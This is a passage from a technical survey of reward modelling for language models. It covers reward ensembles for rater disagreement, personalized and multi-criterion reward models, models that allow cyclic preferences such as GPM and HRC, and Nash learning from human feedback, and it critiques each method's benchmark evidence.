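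A fairly small ensemble of reward functions can approximate how any population of raters with consistent rankings splits on each pair of responses. Suppose a developer could pick k raters at random and copy each one's preferences into a reward function. If p is the share of all raters who prefer A, the ensemble's estimate of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the typical error is at most 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, but they also show that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even when there is only one prompt and the exact split on every pair is known.

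Their practical method adds one reward function at a time, training each to correct the ensemble's remaining errors. The ensembles matched raters' splits better than the best possible single deterministic reward, which predicts that all raters will choose the same response in a pair. This is a weak baseline, because such a reward is off by at least 40 percentage points whenever raters split 60-40. A Bradley-Terry model can predict a 60-40 split, so the result does not show that ensembles estimate splits better than an ordinary reward model.

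An ensemble helps in the next step, when the developer trains a separate language model on each reward function, because responses that a minority prefers can outscore the alternatives under some of the functions. The developer could show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights.

An ensemble does not show which function suits a particular person, so its calibration is not directly comparable with the per-rater accuracies above. Many ensembles can fit the same splits, so a function may not correspond to any real group of raters.

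### Accuracy on Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current reward models identify the response that suits a particular person. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that follows the list and another that avoids it.

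| Model | Accuracy across three topic areas |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the user's list | 97.8% to 99.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without information about the user | 72.4% to 75.9% |
| Bradley-Terry, 8 billion parameters | 57.5% to 60.9% |
| PAL, 8 billion parameters | 48.8% to 51.5% |

The best result without the list, 75.9%, does not measure personalization, because the model knew nothing about the user. Ma and colleagues explain that some personal wishes, such as clear structure and practical advice, overlap with what most people want. Human checkers also rated the chosen responses somewhat higher for general quality. On questions about society and culture, for example, chosen responses averaged 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, and rejected ones averaged 4.30.

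Writing style also partly predicts the answer. A simple classifier given only how often each response used common words such as "the" and "of" was right 61% to 65% of the time. It was more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model, although it had the advantage of training on part of the benchmark.

PAL's chance-level result is weak evidence of its usual performance. The benchmark has only one question per user, so the researchers could not estimate a user's weights from past comparisons. Instead, they trained a network on Chatbot Arena data to predict the weights from a description of the user. In the main test, they also withheld the benchmark's user profiles. Adding them raised the 8-billion-parameter PAL model to between 52.0% and 57.3%, but a 3-billion-parameter version did worse with profiles than without them.

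Higher accuracy on the benchmark also did not reliably lead to better responses. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from a small language model, then had another language model grade the chosen answers against the user's list. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.26. The reward model with the lowest accuracy produced the second-best answers.

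The benchmark's labels come from written lists of wishes, and no user compared the two responses. This matters because people may value personalization less than a model predicts. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) found that people judged personalized responses no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while language models used as judges overrated the personalized ones. They also trained reward models to predict the human ratings, but the predictions correlated only modestly with those ratings.

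## Scoring each criterion separately and combining the scores

Per-rater models infer what people care about from their past choices. A more direct approach is to name the criteria in advance, score every response on each one, and combine the scores. Developers can then see which criterion decided a comparison.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

The simplest combination is a weighted sum with the same weights for every prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that fixed weights are too rigid. Safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to a harmful answer, but it matters little when someone asks for help with algebra. Their reward model, ArmoRM, therefore calculates the weights from the prompt:

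r(x, y) = g₁(x) · s₁(x, y) + … + g_k(x) · s_k(x, y)

Here s_j is the response's predicted score on criterion j, and g_j(x) is the weight of that criterion for prompt x. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1.

ArmoRM starts from an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers froze this model and added a layer that predicts 19 kinds of rating from eight datasets, including helpfulness, correctness, safety and code readability. Most of these ratings favoured long responses, so they subtracted a multiple of the predicted verbosity score from each one, choosing the multiple that removed its correlation with verbosity. They then trained a small network on comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss, to set the weight of each rating in the combined score.

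Suppose two responses explain how vaccines work. Response A is accurate but dry and long, and response B is simpler, friendlier and shorter. If the user wants an explanation for a medical student, the weights might be 0.8 for accuracy, 0.1 for tone and 0.1 for brevity. For a six-year-old, they might be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

| Response | Accuracy | Tone | Brevity | Total for the student | Total for the child |
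|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 3 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 9 | 6.5 | 7.7 |

The Bradley-Terry model gives A an 82% chance of being preferred for the student and B an 89% chance for the child. An ordinary scalar reward model could learn the same reversal because it also takes the prompt as input.

A developer would need a vector model, with one dimension for each criterion, to represent raters who weigh accuracy and tone differently for the same prompt.

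ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses. The Bradley-Terry model it started from scored 83.6. However, ArmoRM also learned from many more ratings and comparisons, including 80,000 pairs from a mathematical reasoning dataset, and one of its largest gains was on reasoning. The result therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from scoring the criteria separately.

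### Rubrics written for each prompt

More recent methods change the criteria themselves from prompt to prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a reference answer and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the answer tells a patient with chest pain to seek urgent care. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a common pitfall 0.9. An AI judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. An answer that meets two essential criteria and avoids one pitfall, but misses an important criterion, gets 2.9/3.6, or 0.81.

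*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which undesirable properties have negative weights. The total is still only a proxy for what the developer wants.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark:

| How the AI judge set the reward | HealthBench score |
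|---|---|
| Overall rating, no further information | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Overall rating, given an AI-written rubric made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Overall rating, given an AI-written rubric made with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Overall rating, given a human-written rubric | 34.8% |

In the last three rows, the judge read the rubric and then gave a single rating. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better overall than adding up scores with fixed weights, which they call brittle. Writing new criteria for each prompt also worked better than using the same generic ones every time.

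HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, which favours this method, and the researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and testing. They also report a relative gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions, which are not graded with rubrics. But these experiments compare rubrics with overall ratings of single responses, so they don't show whether rubrics would do better than asking people to compare two responses.

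### How well separate criteria predict human choices

Jahan and colleagues tested a weighted sum on human choices. They scored pairs of long answers on nine criteria, using language models and simpler tools such as a grammar checker. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choice from the differences between the two answers' scores. The regression had 68% accuracy and GPT-4o had 69%, a gap that chance could explain with about 1,400 test pairs. Giving GPT-4o the definitions of the nine criteria raised its accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

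| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

The negative weight for relevance is puzzling because people presumably do not want irrelevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that relevance and grammar may hardly differ between the two answers, and that long-winded answers may score high on relevance but lose. The criteria may also overlap. The regression weight measures the effect of relevance when coherence and completeness are held fixed, but an AI judge may score the same answers highly on all three. If differences in relevance and coherence had equal spread and a correlation of 0.8, more relevant answers would still tend to win when relevance is considered alone, because −0.31 + 0.8 × 0.59 is positive.

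Overlap between the criteria does little harm when the goal is to predict choices between existing answers. It matters more if a developer uses the weighted sum of scores as a reward, because training could then produce coherent, complete answers to the wrong question.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* provides a better-controlled comparison of ratings and choices. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had raters judge the same pairs of responses in both ways. Raters first scored each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of data:

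| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five criteria | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength of preference | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strong preferences counting more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with strong preferences counting more | 93.7 |

Ratings and comparisons worked about equally well, as long as the comparisons included strength of preference. The four extra criteria did not improve on helpfulness alone. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so differences of around half a point could be due to chance.

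The combination may have helped because the two kinds of data contain different information. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that criterion scores imply a preference between two responses, but a preference does not show which criteria each response met. Two responses can also have the same score even when people prefer one of them. In HelpSteer2, raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

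These data contain little information about disagreement between raters, because Wang and colleagues removed about 10% of the pairs when the raters' answers were too far apart. They removed another 22% because the average preference rounded to zero.

Training on criterion ratings can also improve an overall score that is not calculated from the criterion scores. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network to produce an overall score, learned from comparisons, and separate criterion scores, learned from ratings. With a 2-billion-parameter model and the smaller of two training sets, the overall score reached 71.0 on RewardBench, compared with 64.2 for a model trained only on the comparisons. The average of the criterion scores reached 65.4, compared with 55.8 for a model trained only on the ratings.

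The joint model had more data than either of the others, so the gain may come from the extra data rather than the separate criteria. When the researchers trained a language model against the ordinary Bradley-Terry reward, quality as measured by a larger reward model rose and then fell, but it kept rising when they used the joint model instead.

### Scoring one response or comparing two

Criteria seem to predict human choices better when the judge compares the two responses on each criterion. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,785 human judgements of computer code, with the same language model as judge throughout. Each human judgement favoured one response or was a tie.

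| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Score each response on each criterion, then compare totals (five methods) | 48.1% to 55.0% |
| Compare the two responses overall | 60.4% |
| Compare the two responses on each criterion, then decide | 61.8% |
| Full CriterAlign method | 66.3% |

Most of the full method's advantage over the overall comparison comes from written guidance about what people in the training data cared about. Adding that guidance to the overall comparison raised its accuracy to 64.4%, so the rest of the method contributed about two percentage points.

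In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with human experts. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents of excellent, good or intermediate quality. Fifty-one lawyers then compared pairs of documents for some tasks and scored documents with an expert-written rubric for others. Lawyers comparing pairs preferred the document meant to be better 66.9% of the time, while the rubric scores were higher for that document 54.2% of the time. Comparing a pair took a median of 1.9 minutes, and scoring one document took 4.7.

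The rubrics may have been too coarse to detect the differences. When the researchers compared documents of different intended quality on each criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties.

Length may explain much of the gap. In a follow-up, the researchers rewrote the weaker documents to reverse which was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share would leave roughly 56%, close to the rubric's result. But length may be part of what makes a legal document thorough.

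*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) also objects that the experiment's instructions changed every aspect of quality together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to capture those differences. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about responses that are better on one criterion and worse on another.

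### When combining criteria can produce a cycle

For a given prompt, ArmoRM, rubrics that add up points, and Jahan and colleagues' regression give each response a single total, so they cannot produce cycles. Comparing responses criterion by criterion may produce cycles if the weights can change with the pair.

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, propose a model in which people consider only the criteria on which two options differ most:

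P(A over B) = σ( sum of w_j · (a_j − b_j) over the selected criteria )

Here a_j and b_j are the scores of A and B on criterion j. The weights w_j are the same for every pair, but the criteria the rater uses can differ. For example, the earlier responses A (3, 1, 2), B (2, 3, 1) and C (1, 2, 3) are scored on accuracy, tone and brevity. If every weight is 1 and the rater uses only the criterion with the largest difference, the rater prefers B to A on tone, C to B on brevity and A to C on accuracy, each 88% of the time. If the rater used all three criteria, every pair would tie.

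The model can also weaken a preference without creating a cycle. Bower and Balzano give the example of people judging which of two legislative districts had the more compact shape. District A beat B 100% of the time and B beat C 67% of the time, but A beat C only 70% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity but not the moderate form. They suggest that people relied on one obvious feature when comparing A with either of the others, but had to consider many features when comparing B with C.

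CriterAlign also chooses its criteria after seeing both responses, and a language model decides how to weigh the results. This procedure does not rule out cycles.

A majority vote among criteria can create cycles even when the criteria stay the same. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show this with results from MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models that covers 57 subjects. On formal logic, three models had these results:

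| Model | Accuracy | Time in seconds | Answer length in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If higher accuracy, less time and shorter answers count as better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

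That figure shows that cycles exist in most subjects, but not that they are common. The search covered every combination of three models and three of the six measures, roughly 30,000 per subject. In a separate analysis of selected sets of three models and three measures, only 1.7% of the votes produced a cycle, compared with the 5.6% expected from random rankings. Many of those sets included several nearly identical measures of accuracy. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, and sets of various sizes, 19% of the votes failed to give a consistent ranking.

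The voting rule produces these cycles, since no person compared the models and each measure ranks them consistently. A weighted sum would rank the same models without a cycle. If it adds one point per percentage point of accuracy and subtracts 50 per second and 10 per byte, GPT-4 scores about 29, Qwen1.5 about 13 and GPT-3.5 about 10.

The MMLU result would apply to human raters only if they also chose by counting the criteria each option wins. A developer who combines criteria by majority vote could therefore add cycles that are not in the raters' preferences.

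## Reward models that permit cycles and how well they fit

Comparing responses criterion by criterion can produce cycles as a side effect. Other models represent cycles directly by scoring pairs of responses, without naming any criteria. These scores are skew-symmetric, so the score for A over B is the negative of the score for B over A, but the scores around a loop (such as A over B, B over C, and C over A) do not have to add up to zero.

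### Two points for each item

Chen and Joachims introduced the blade-chest model in 2016 for games and other contests. Each player has two points in the same space, a "blade" for attack and a "chest" for the weak spot. Players do well when their own blade is close to the opponent's chest and the opponent's blade is far from theirs. For responses A and B, the preference score for A over B is

‖B_blade − A_chest‖² − ‖A_blade − B_chest‖²

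Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023) explain in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* how this produces the cycle in rock-paper-scissors. Rock's blade is placed at scissors' chest, scissors' blade at paper's chest, and paper's blade at rock's chest. If the three chests are the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, rock's blade is at distance 0 from scissors' chest, and scissors' blade is at distance 1 from rock's chest. The score is then 1, so rock beats scissors 73% of the time, and the other two pairs work the same way. With sides of length 2, each of these win rates is 98%.

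If every response has the same chest, the formula is identical to that of the ideal-point model, in which a rater's score for A over B is ‖θ − b‖² − ‖θ − a‖². The shared chest is the ideal point θ, and the blades are the response positions a and b. Cycles become possible when the chests differ, because the model then measures distance from a point that changes with the pair.

Expanding the squares splits the score into two parts:

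2 · ( A_blade · B_chest − B_blade · A_chest ) + q(A) − q(B), where q(y) = ‖y_chest‖² − ‖y_blade‖²

Only the first part can produce cycles, since the second is a difference between two ordinary scores. Researchers often use the first part alone, known as the inner-product form, and add a free score for each item. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, add such a score to both the distance form and the inner-product form, which makes Bradley-Terry the special case where every blade and chest is zero. With these scores, the two forms can make exactly the same predictions.

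Models that permit cycles are harder to fit. When Bradley-Terry gives each item its own score, the log-likelihood is concave, so a search for the best scores cannot get stuck at a worse local maximum. Makhijani and Ugander prove that no model that describes each item by a list of numbers can both have a concave log-likelihood and allow cycles.

If the logarithm of a model's win probability is concave, the model cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than 50% of the time. Let f(A, B) be the probability that A beats B, where each item is represented by a list of numbers. Concavity means that the logarithm of f at an average of several points is at least the average of the logarithms of f at those points. The average of the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A) is (M, M), where M = (A + B + C)/3. In a cycle, f is above 50% for all three pairs, so f(M, M) must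 also be above 50%. But an item beats an identical one exactly 50% of the time, so this is a contradiction.

This drawback matters less for language models, because a neural-network reward model has no guarantee against false maxima even with Bradley-Terry.

### The General Preference Model

The General Preference Model (GPM), which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* presented at the ICML conference in 2025, applies the inner-product form to text. A language model reads a prompt and one response and computes an embedding. In two dimensions, response A has the embedding (x_A, y_A), and the preference score is

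s(A over B) = x_A · y_B − y_A · x_B

Here x is the blade and y is the chest. Swapping A and B reverses the sign. In matrix notation, the model rotates A's embedding by a quarter turn and takes the dot product of the result with B's embedding. The matrix that performs this rotation is the "skew-symmetric operator". With more dimensions, the model splits the coordinates into pairs, does the same calculation for each pair, and adds the results.

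Bradley-Terry is a special case. If every response has the embedding (r(y), 1), the score for A over B is r(A) − r(B).

If the embeddings have length 1, the score is the sine of the angle from A to B. Three responses at 0, 120 and 240 degrees form a cycle:

| Response | Angle | Embedding | Beats | Preference score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) | B | 0.866 | 70% |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.866) | C | 0.866 | 70% |
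| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.866) | A | 0.866 | 70% |

Bradley-Terry would again predict 50% for every pair. A developer who trains a language model on these scores needs a rule for when no response beats all the others.

The same formula can also represent preferences that contain no cycle but still don't fit Bradley-Terry. With responses A, B and C at 0, 78 and 156 degrees, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73%, and A beats C 60%. No Bradley-Terry scores can match these figures, as shown at the start. The figures also violate moderate stochastic transitivity, so no moderate utility model can match them either.

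*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that when the number of responses is even, an embedding with that many dimensions can reproduce any set of preference scores among them. A four-dimensional embedding can therefore fit any preferences among four responses to one prompt, so data from that prompt alone could not contradict the model. As with ideal-point models, the model makes testable predictions only because the same network computes the embeddings for every prompt.

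The researchers trained a slightly different version from the one in the theory, fixing the length of every embedding at 1 and multiplying each pair of coordinates by a scale that depends on the prompt. In this version, Bradley-Terry is only a limiting case, where the responses lie so close together on the circle that the sine of the angle between them is almost proportional to the angle.

GPM also takes little compute to run. Some earlier models process both responses together and can represent cycles too, but they need a separate pass through the language model for every pair. Comparing every pair among 100 responses takes them 4,950 passes, while GPM needs 100 and some simple arithmetic. Their results can also depend on the order of the two responses, which GPM's formula rules out.

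### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Any set of preference scores can be split into a transitive part that ranks the responses and a cyclic part that does not. Each response's average is the mean of its scores against all the responses, counting 0 against itself. The transitive part of the preference score between two responses is the difference between their averages, and the cyclic part is the remainder.

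In the earlier uneven cycle, 60% of raters preferred A to B, 60% preferred B to C, and 80% preferred C to A. The averages are −0.327 for A, 0 for B and 0.327 for C, which gives:

| Pair | Preference score | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.405 | −0.327 | 0.732 |
| B over C | 0.405 | −0.327 | 0.732 |
| C over A | 1.386 | 0.654 | 0.732 |

The transitive part ranks the responses C, B, A, the same order as the Bradley-Terry fit. In the cyclic part, each response beats the next one around the loop by the same amount. Adding a fourth response would change the averages, so the split between the two parts depends on which responses are in the set.

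The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), from *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (ICML 2026), builds this split into the reward model. It computes an ordinary score r(y) and a GPM embedding for each response, and adds the two parts:

s(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + (GPM score for A over B)

This has the same structure as the inner-product blade-chest model with a free score for each item. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) had also combined the two parts, but fitted a separate list of numbers for every item instead of computing it from text.

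HRC separates the ranking from the cyclic part cleanly only if the embeddings average to zero. Otherwise the "cyclic" part favours some responses over others on average, which makes it partly a ranking. In one trained model, where each embedding has length 1, the average embedding was about (0.13, −0.51), which has length 0.53. The size of HRC's cyclic part therefore does not measure how cyclic the preferences are.

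### A response that beats a whole cycle

The argument for adding a separate score concerns prompts with one good response and several flawed ones, such as when responses A, B and C form a cycle but D is better than all three.

A two-dimensional GPM cannot represent a cycle among A, B and C when D beats all three. For example, if A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, their embeddings add up to zero. D's scores against them must then also add up to zero, so the scores cannot all be positive. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that the same problem arises for any cycle in two dimensions.

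With four dimensions, the first two coordinates can represent the cycle and the other two can give D its lead. The paper still concludes that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle for which no embedding of D gives it that lead. Its proof fixes the cycle's embeddings in advance, using the same angles in every pair of coordinates, and then shows that no embedding of D works. A trained model could have different embeddings for the cycle, so the proof does not show that a larger GPM cannot represent such preferences. GPM's own theorem guarantees that four dimensions are enough for any four responses.

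HRC can be written as a GPM with two more coordinates, r(y) and a constant, so a larger GPM without the length restriction can represent everything HRC can. If HRC has an advantage, it is probably that a network learns overall quality more easily when one output is reserved for it.

The researchers tested this on artificial data. They used UltraFeedback prompts with four responses each. Three of the responses formed a cycle, and the fourth was better than the others on every criterion used. Half of the six pairs include the best response, so a model that identifies it but guesses on the other pairs is right 75% of the time. HRC reached 75% accuracy sooner than a four-dimensional GPM and finished with higher accuracy. A two-dimensional GPM failed to learn the cycle, as the theory predicts.

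### The test on constructed cycles

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tested GPM on the four datasets of cycles described earlier, in which the criterion for preference changes from pair to pair. Both reward models used Gemma-2B-it, a language model with 2 billion parameters.

| Criteria that form the cycle | Bradley-Terry | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
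| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

When preferences among three responses form a cycle, a scalar reward model can predict at most two of the three pairs correctly, or 67%. Bradley-Terry came close to this limit on three of the datasets.

The test shows that GPM can learn cycles. It does not show that people's preferences contain them, and the ratings behind these cycles came from an AI. The test also gives little evidence that GPM would predict a cycle among responses to a new prompt, because the models were trained on a few hundred examples 50 times over and the reported accuracy is "on the training dataset but with different comparison pairs".

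The paper also argues that cycles can occur when the question and the evaluation criteria stay the same. One of its examples has three answers about the history of the Mississippi Arts Center in Jackson:

| Answer | Main fault | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mixes up several institutions | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | Wrong founding year and location | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
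| C | Describes the Mississippi Museum of Art | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

According to the paper, people might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is about the right institution, and C to A because C is thorough. The ratings give little support for the preference for B over C, since C is rated higher on everything except truthfulness. The paper also attributes the preferences for B over C and C over A to different imagined evaluators, so any cycle could exist only in the pooled majority and not in any one person's preferences.

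### RewardBench

GPM also did better than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* later trained both models again and added HRC. The table gives each model's best average among the embedding sizes tested:

| Base model | Reward model | *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* | *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Bradley-Terry | 74.9% | 79.8% |
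| | GPM | 82.3% | 81.0% |
| | HRC | Not tested | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Bradley-Terry | 90.6% | 90.5% |
| | GPM | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| | HRC | Not tested | 92.0% |

The ability to represent cycles cannot explain these gains. Each RewardBench item has one preferred and one rejected response, and a cycle needs at least three responses. A scalar reward model could in principle get every item right by giving the preferred response a higher score.

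The training data also consisted of pairs, about 80,000 in total. If a prompt has only one pair, a scalar score can always fit its data. Any cycle that GPM predicts among new responses is then an extrapolation from other prompts. Neither study checked such predictions against human judgements of all three pairs.

With the smaller base model, GPM's lead over Bradley-Terry shrank from 7.4 percentage points in the first study to 1.2 in the second, mostly because Bradley-Terry did 4.9 points better. This may be due to a training setting that divides preference scores by 0.1 before calculating the loss, which makes them ten times larger. The second study used it for both models, while the first describes it only for GPM.

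Two other features of GPM, the length restriction and the prompt-dependent scale, are unlikely to explain the original lead, because a two-dimensional GPM without either still scored 81.0% in the first study.

The gains also varied by prompt type. With the smaller base model, the best GPM beat Bradley-Terry by about 12 points on both ordinary and difficult chat prompts and by 5.6 points on reasoning, but was slightly worse on safety. With the larger base model, it scored 5 points higher than Bradley-Terry on ordinary chat and 1 point lower on reasoning.

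### RewardBench 2

The main test of HRC used RewardBench 2, where a reward model usually has to find the correct response among four. The averages cover six types of prompt:

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | GPM, best size | HRC, best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

This task only requires a model to rank the correct response first out of four, which a scalar score can do. The four responses could form a cycle, but the model does not need to represent it. GPM's ability to represent cycles brought no clear benefit here, since GPM matched Bradley-Terry on the larger base model.

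HRC's lead is small enough that chance could explain much of it. Removing individual components of HRC changed the average by between −1.14 and +0.58 points. The highest average for the larger base model, 71.25%, came from a version of HRC without the length restriction on embeddings.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* highlights the "Ties" prompts, which have several equally valid answers. On these, HRC scored 74.51% with the larger base model, compared with 73.53% for both Bradley-Terry and the best GPM. All scores in this category are multiples of 1/102, so the difference is a single prompt. On mathematics, HRC's best overall version scored 60.11%, compared with 64.48% for Bradley-Terry.

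### Games, votes and baseball

Game and sports data allow a more direct test, because the same opponents meet many times. Researchers can count the cycles in the win rates and check whether a model that permits cycles predicts new results better.

Makhijani and Ugander found few cycles in most of their data. Seven elections each had between 0 and 18 cyclic triples. Among 100 jokes from the Jester dataset, 90 of 161,700 triples formed a cycle. The exception was the video game *Super Street Fighter IV*, in which 476 of the 6,545 triples of characters (7%) formed a cycle. Some of these cycles are probably due to chance, because the data averaged 42 games per pair.

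Duan and colleagues report a much higher rate, 23.9% of all possible loops, for a smaller set of Street Fighter games. They count two loops for each triple, one in each direction. If every pair of characters has one winner, at most 13.6% of the loops among 35 characters can be cycles. Their count may therefore include tied pairs, which are likely with only about eight games per pair.

Duan and colleagues also measured how often each model predicted the winner of a new comparison:

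| Data | Bradley-Terry | Blade-chest | Duan and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of sushi | 65.8% | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| Jester jokes | 62.4% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| Votes in one election | 65.3% | 65.3% | 65.4% |
| Street Fighter | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.6% |

The paper describes its model as an improvement, but every gain over Bradley-Terry is smaller than the reported margins of error, which range from 0.2 to 0.8 points.

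A model that cannot represent cycles can also have nearly the same accuracy as one that can. Duan and colleagues give an invented example with eight pairs of players. A scalar model predicts the wrong winner for two of the pairs, but these pairs account for only 6 of the 96 games. Its accuracy is 64.6%, compared with 66.7% for a model that gets every pair right. If a developer cares about which response wins each pair, it is better to count the pairs whose majority a model gets wrong.

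Makhijani and Ugander propose another model that permits cycles. Each item has three skills, two items compete on each skill in an independent noisy contest, and the item that wins at least two contests wins overall. This is a random version of the rater who counts criteria. With the earlier marks of A (3, 1, 2), B (2, 3, 1) and C (1, 2, 3) and logistic noise, A beats B 58% of the time, and B beats C and C beats A equally often. They prove that three skills are enough for cycles of any length in which every win is almost certain.

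On the Jester jokes, this model's predicted probabilities had an error of 0.021, compared with 0.031 for a blade-chest model with the same number of parameters. Cycles are unlikely to be the main reason for the lower error, because few of the jokes' triples are cyclic. Makhijani and Ugander did not report the error for plain Bradley-Terry, so their results do not show how much permitting cycles helps. On Street Fighter, their model and blade-chest had equal errors. Their model's predictions there mostly followed a single ranking, and the strongest cycle it predicted included a win rate of only 59%.

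The best evidence for a practical benefit comes from baseball. Spearing and colleagues start from Bradley-Terry and add an adjustment for each pair of teams:

preference score for i over k = r_i − r_k + θ_ik

A positive θ_ik means that team i does better against team k than their overall skills suggest. Estimating each θ_ik separately would take too much data, so the model sorts the pairs of teams into a few groups and gives every pair in a group the same value. It also groups teams of similar skill. In each of nine seasons of American League games, it predicted held-out results better than Bradley-Terry and earlier models that permit cycles.

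Part of this gain may come from grouping the teams by skill, which could improve predictions even without adjustments. A nonzero adjustment also doesn't necessarily produce a cycle.

Spearing and colleagues also point out that if rock meets scissors more often than paper meets either of them, Bradley-Terry ranks rock first, though none of the three is better overall. Similarly, when preferences are cyclic, a scalar reward model's ranking could depend on which pairs raters happened to judge most often.

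Their method needs the same teams to play each other repeatedly. A reward model for text has to calculate any adjustment from the responses themselves, as GPM and HRC do.

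## Training language models when no response beats all others

Ordinary RLHF trains a language model towards the response with the highest score. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no response is best, so the developer needs a different target. A reward model that permits cycles, such as GPM or HRC, can represent these preferences but does not determine what that target should be.

### A game between two language models

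*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines the target through a game. Two language models answer the same prompt, and a preference model estimates the probability that people prefer the first answer. Each player chooses how often to give each response. The solution is the strategy π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

The two players' chances of winning add up to 100% and both have the same options, so neither can guarantee itself more than 50%. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that some strategy guarantees at least 50%. If both players use such a strategy, neither can gain by switching alone, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium.

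Take the cycle in which each majority is two thirds, and suppose the model gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Its chances of winning are:

- against an opponent that always answers A: a/2 + b/3 + 2c/3
- against one that always answers B: 2a/3 + b/2 + c/3
- against one that always answers C: a/3 + 2b/3 + c/2

These add up to 1.5 whatever the probabilities are, so the lowest is at most one half, and it reaches one half only if all three equal one half. The first equals one half only if b = c, and the second only if a = c, so the solution is to give each response one third of the time. A model that always answered A would lose two thirds of the time to one that always answered C.

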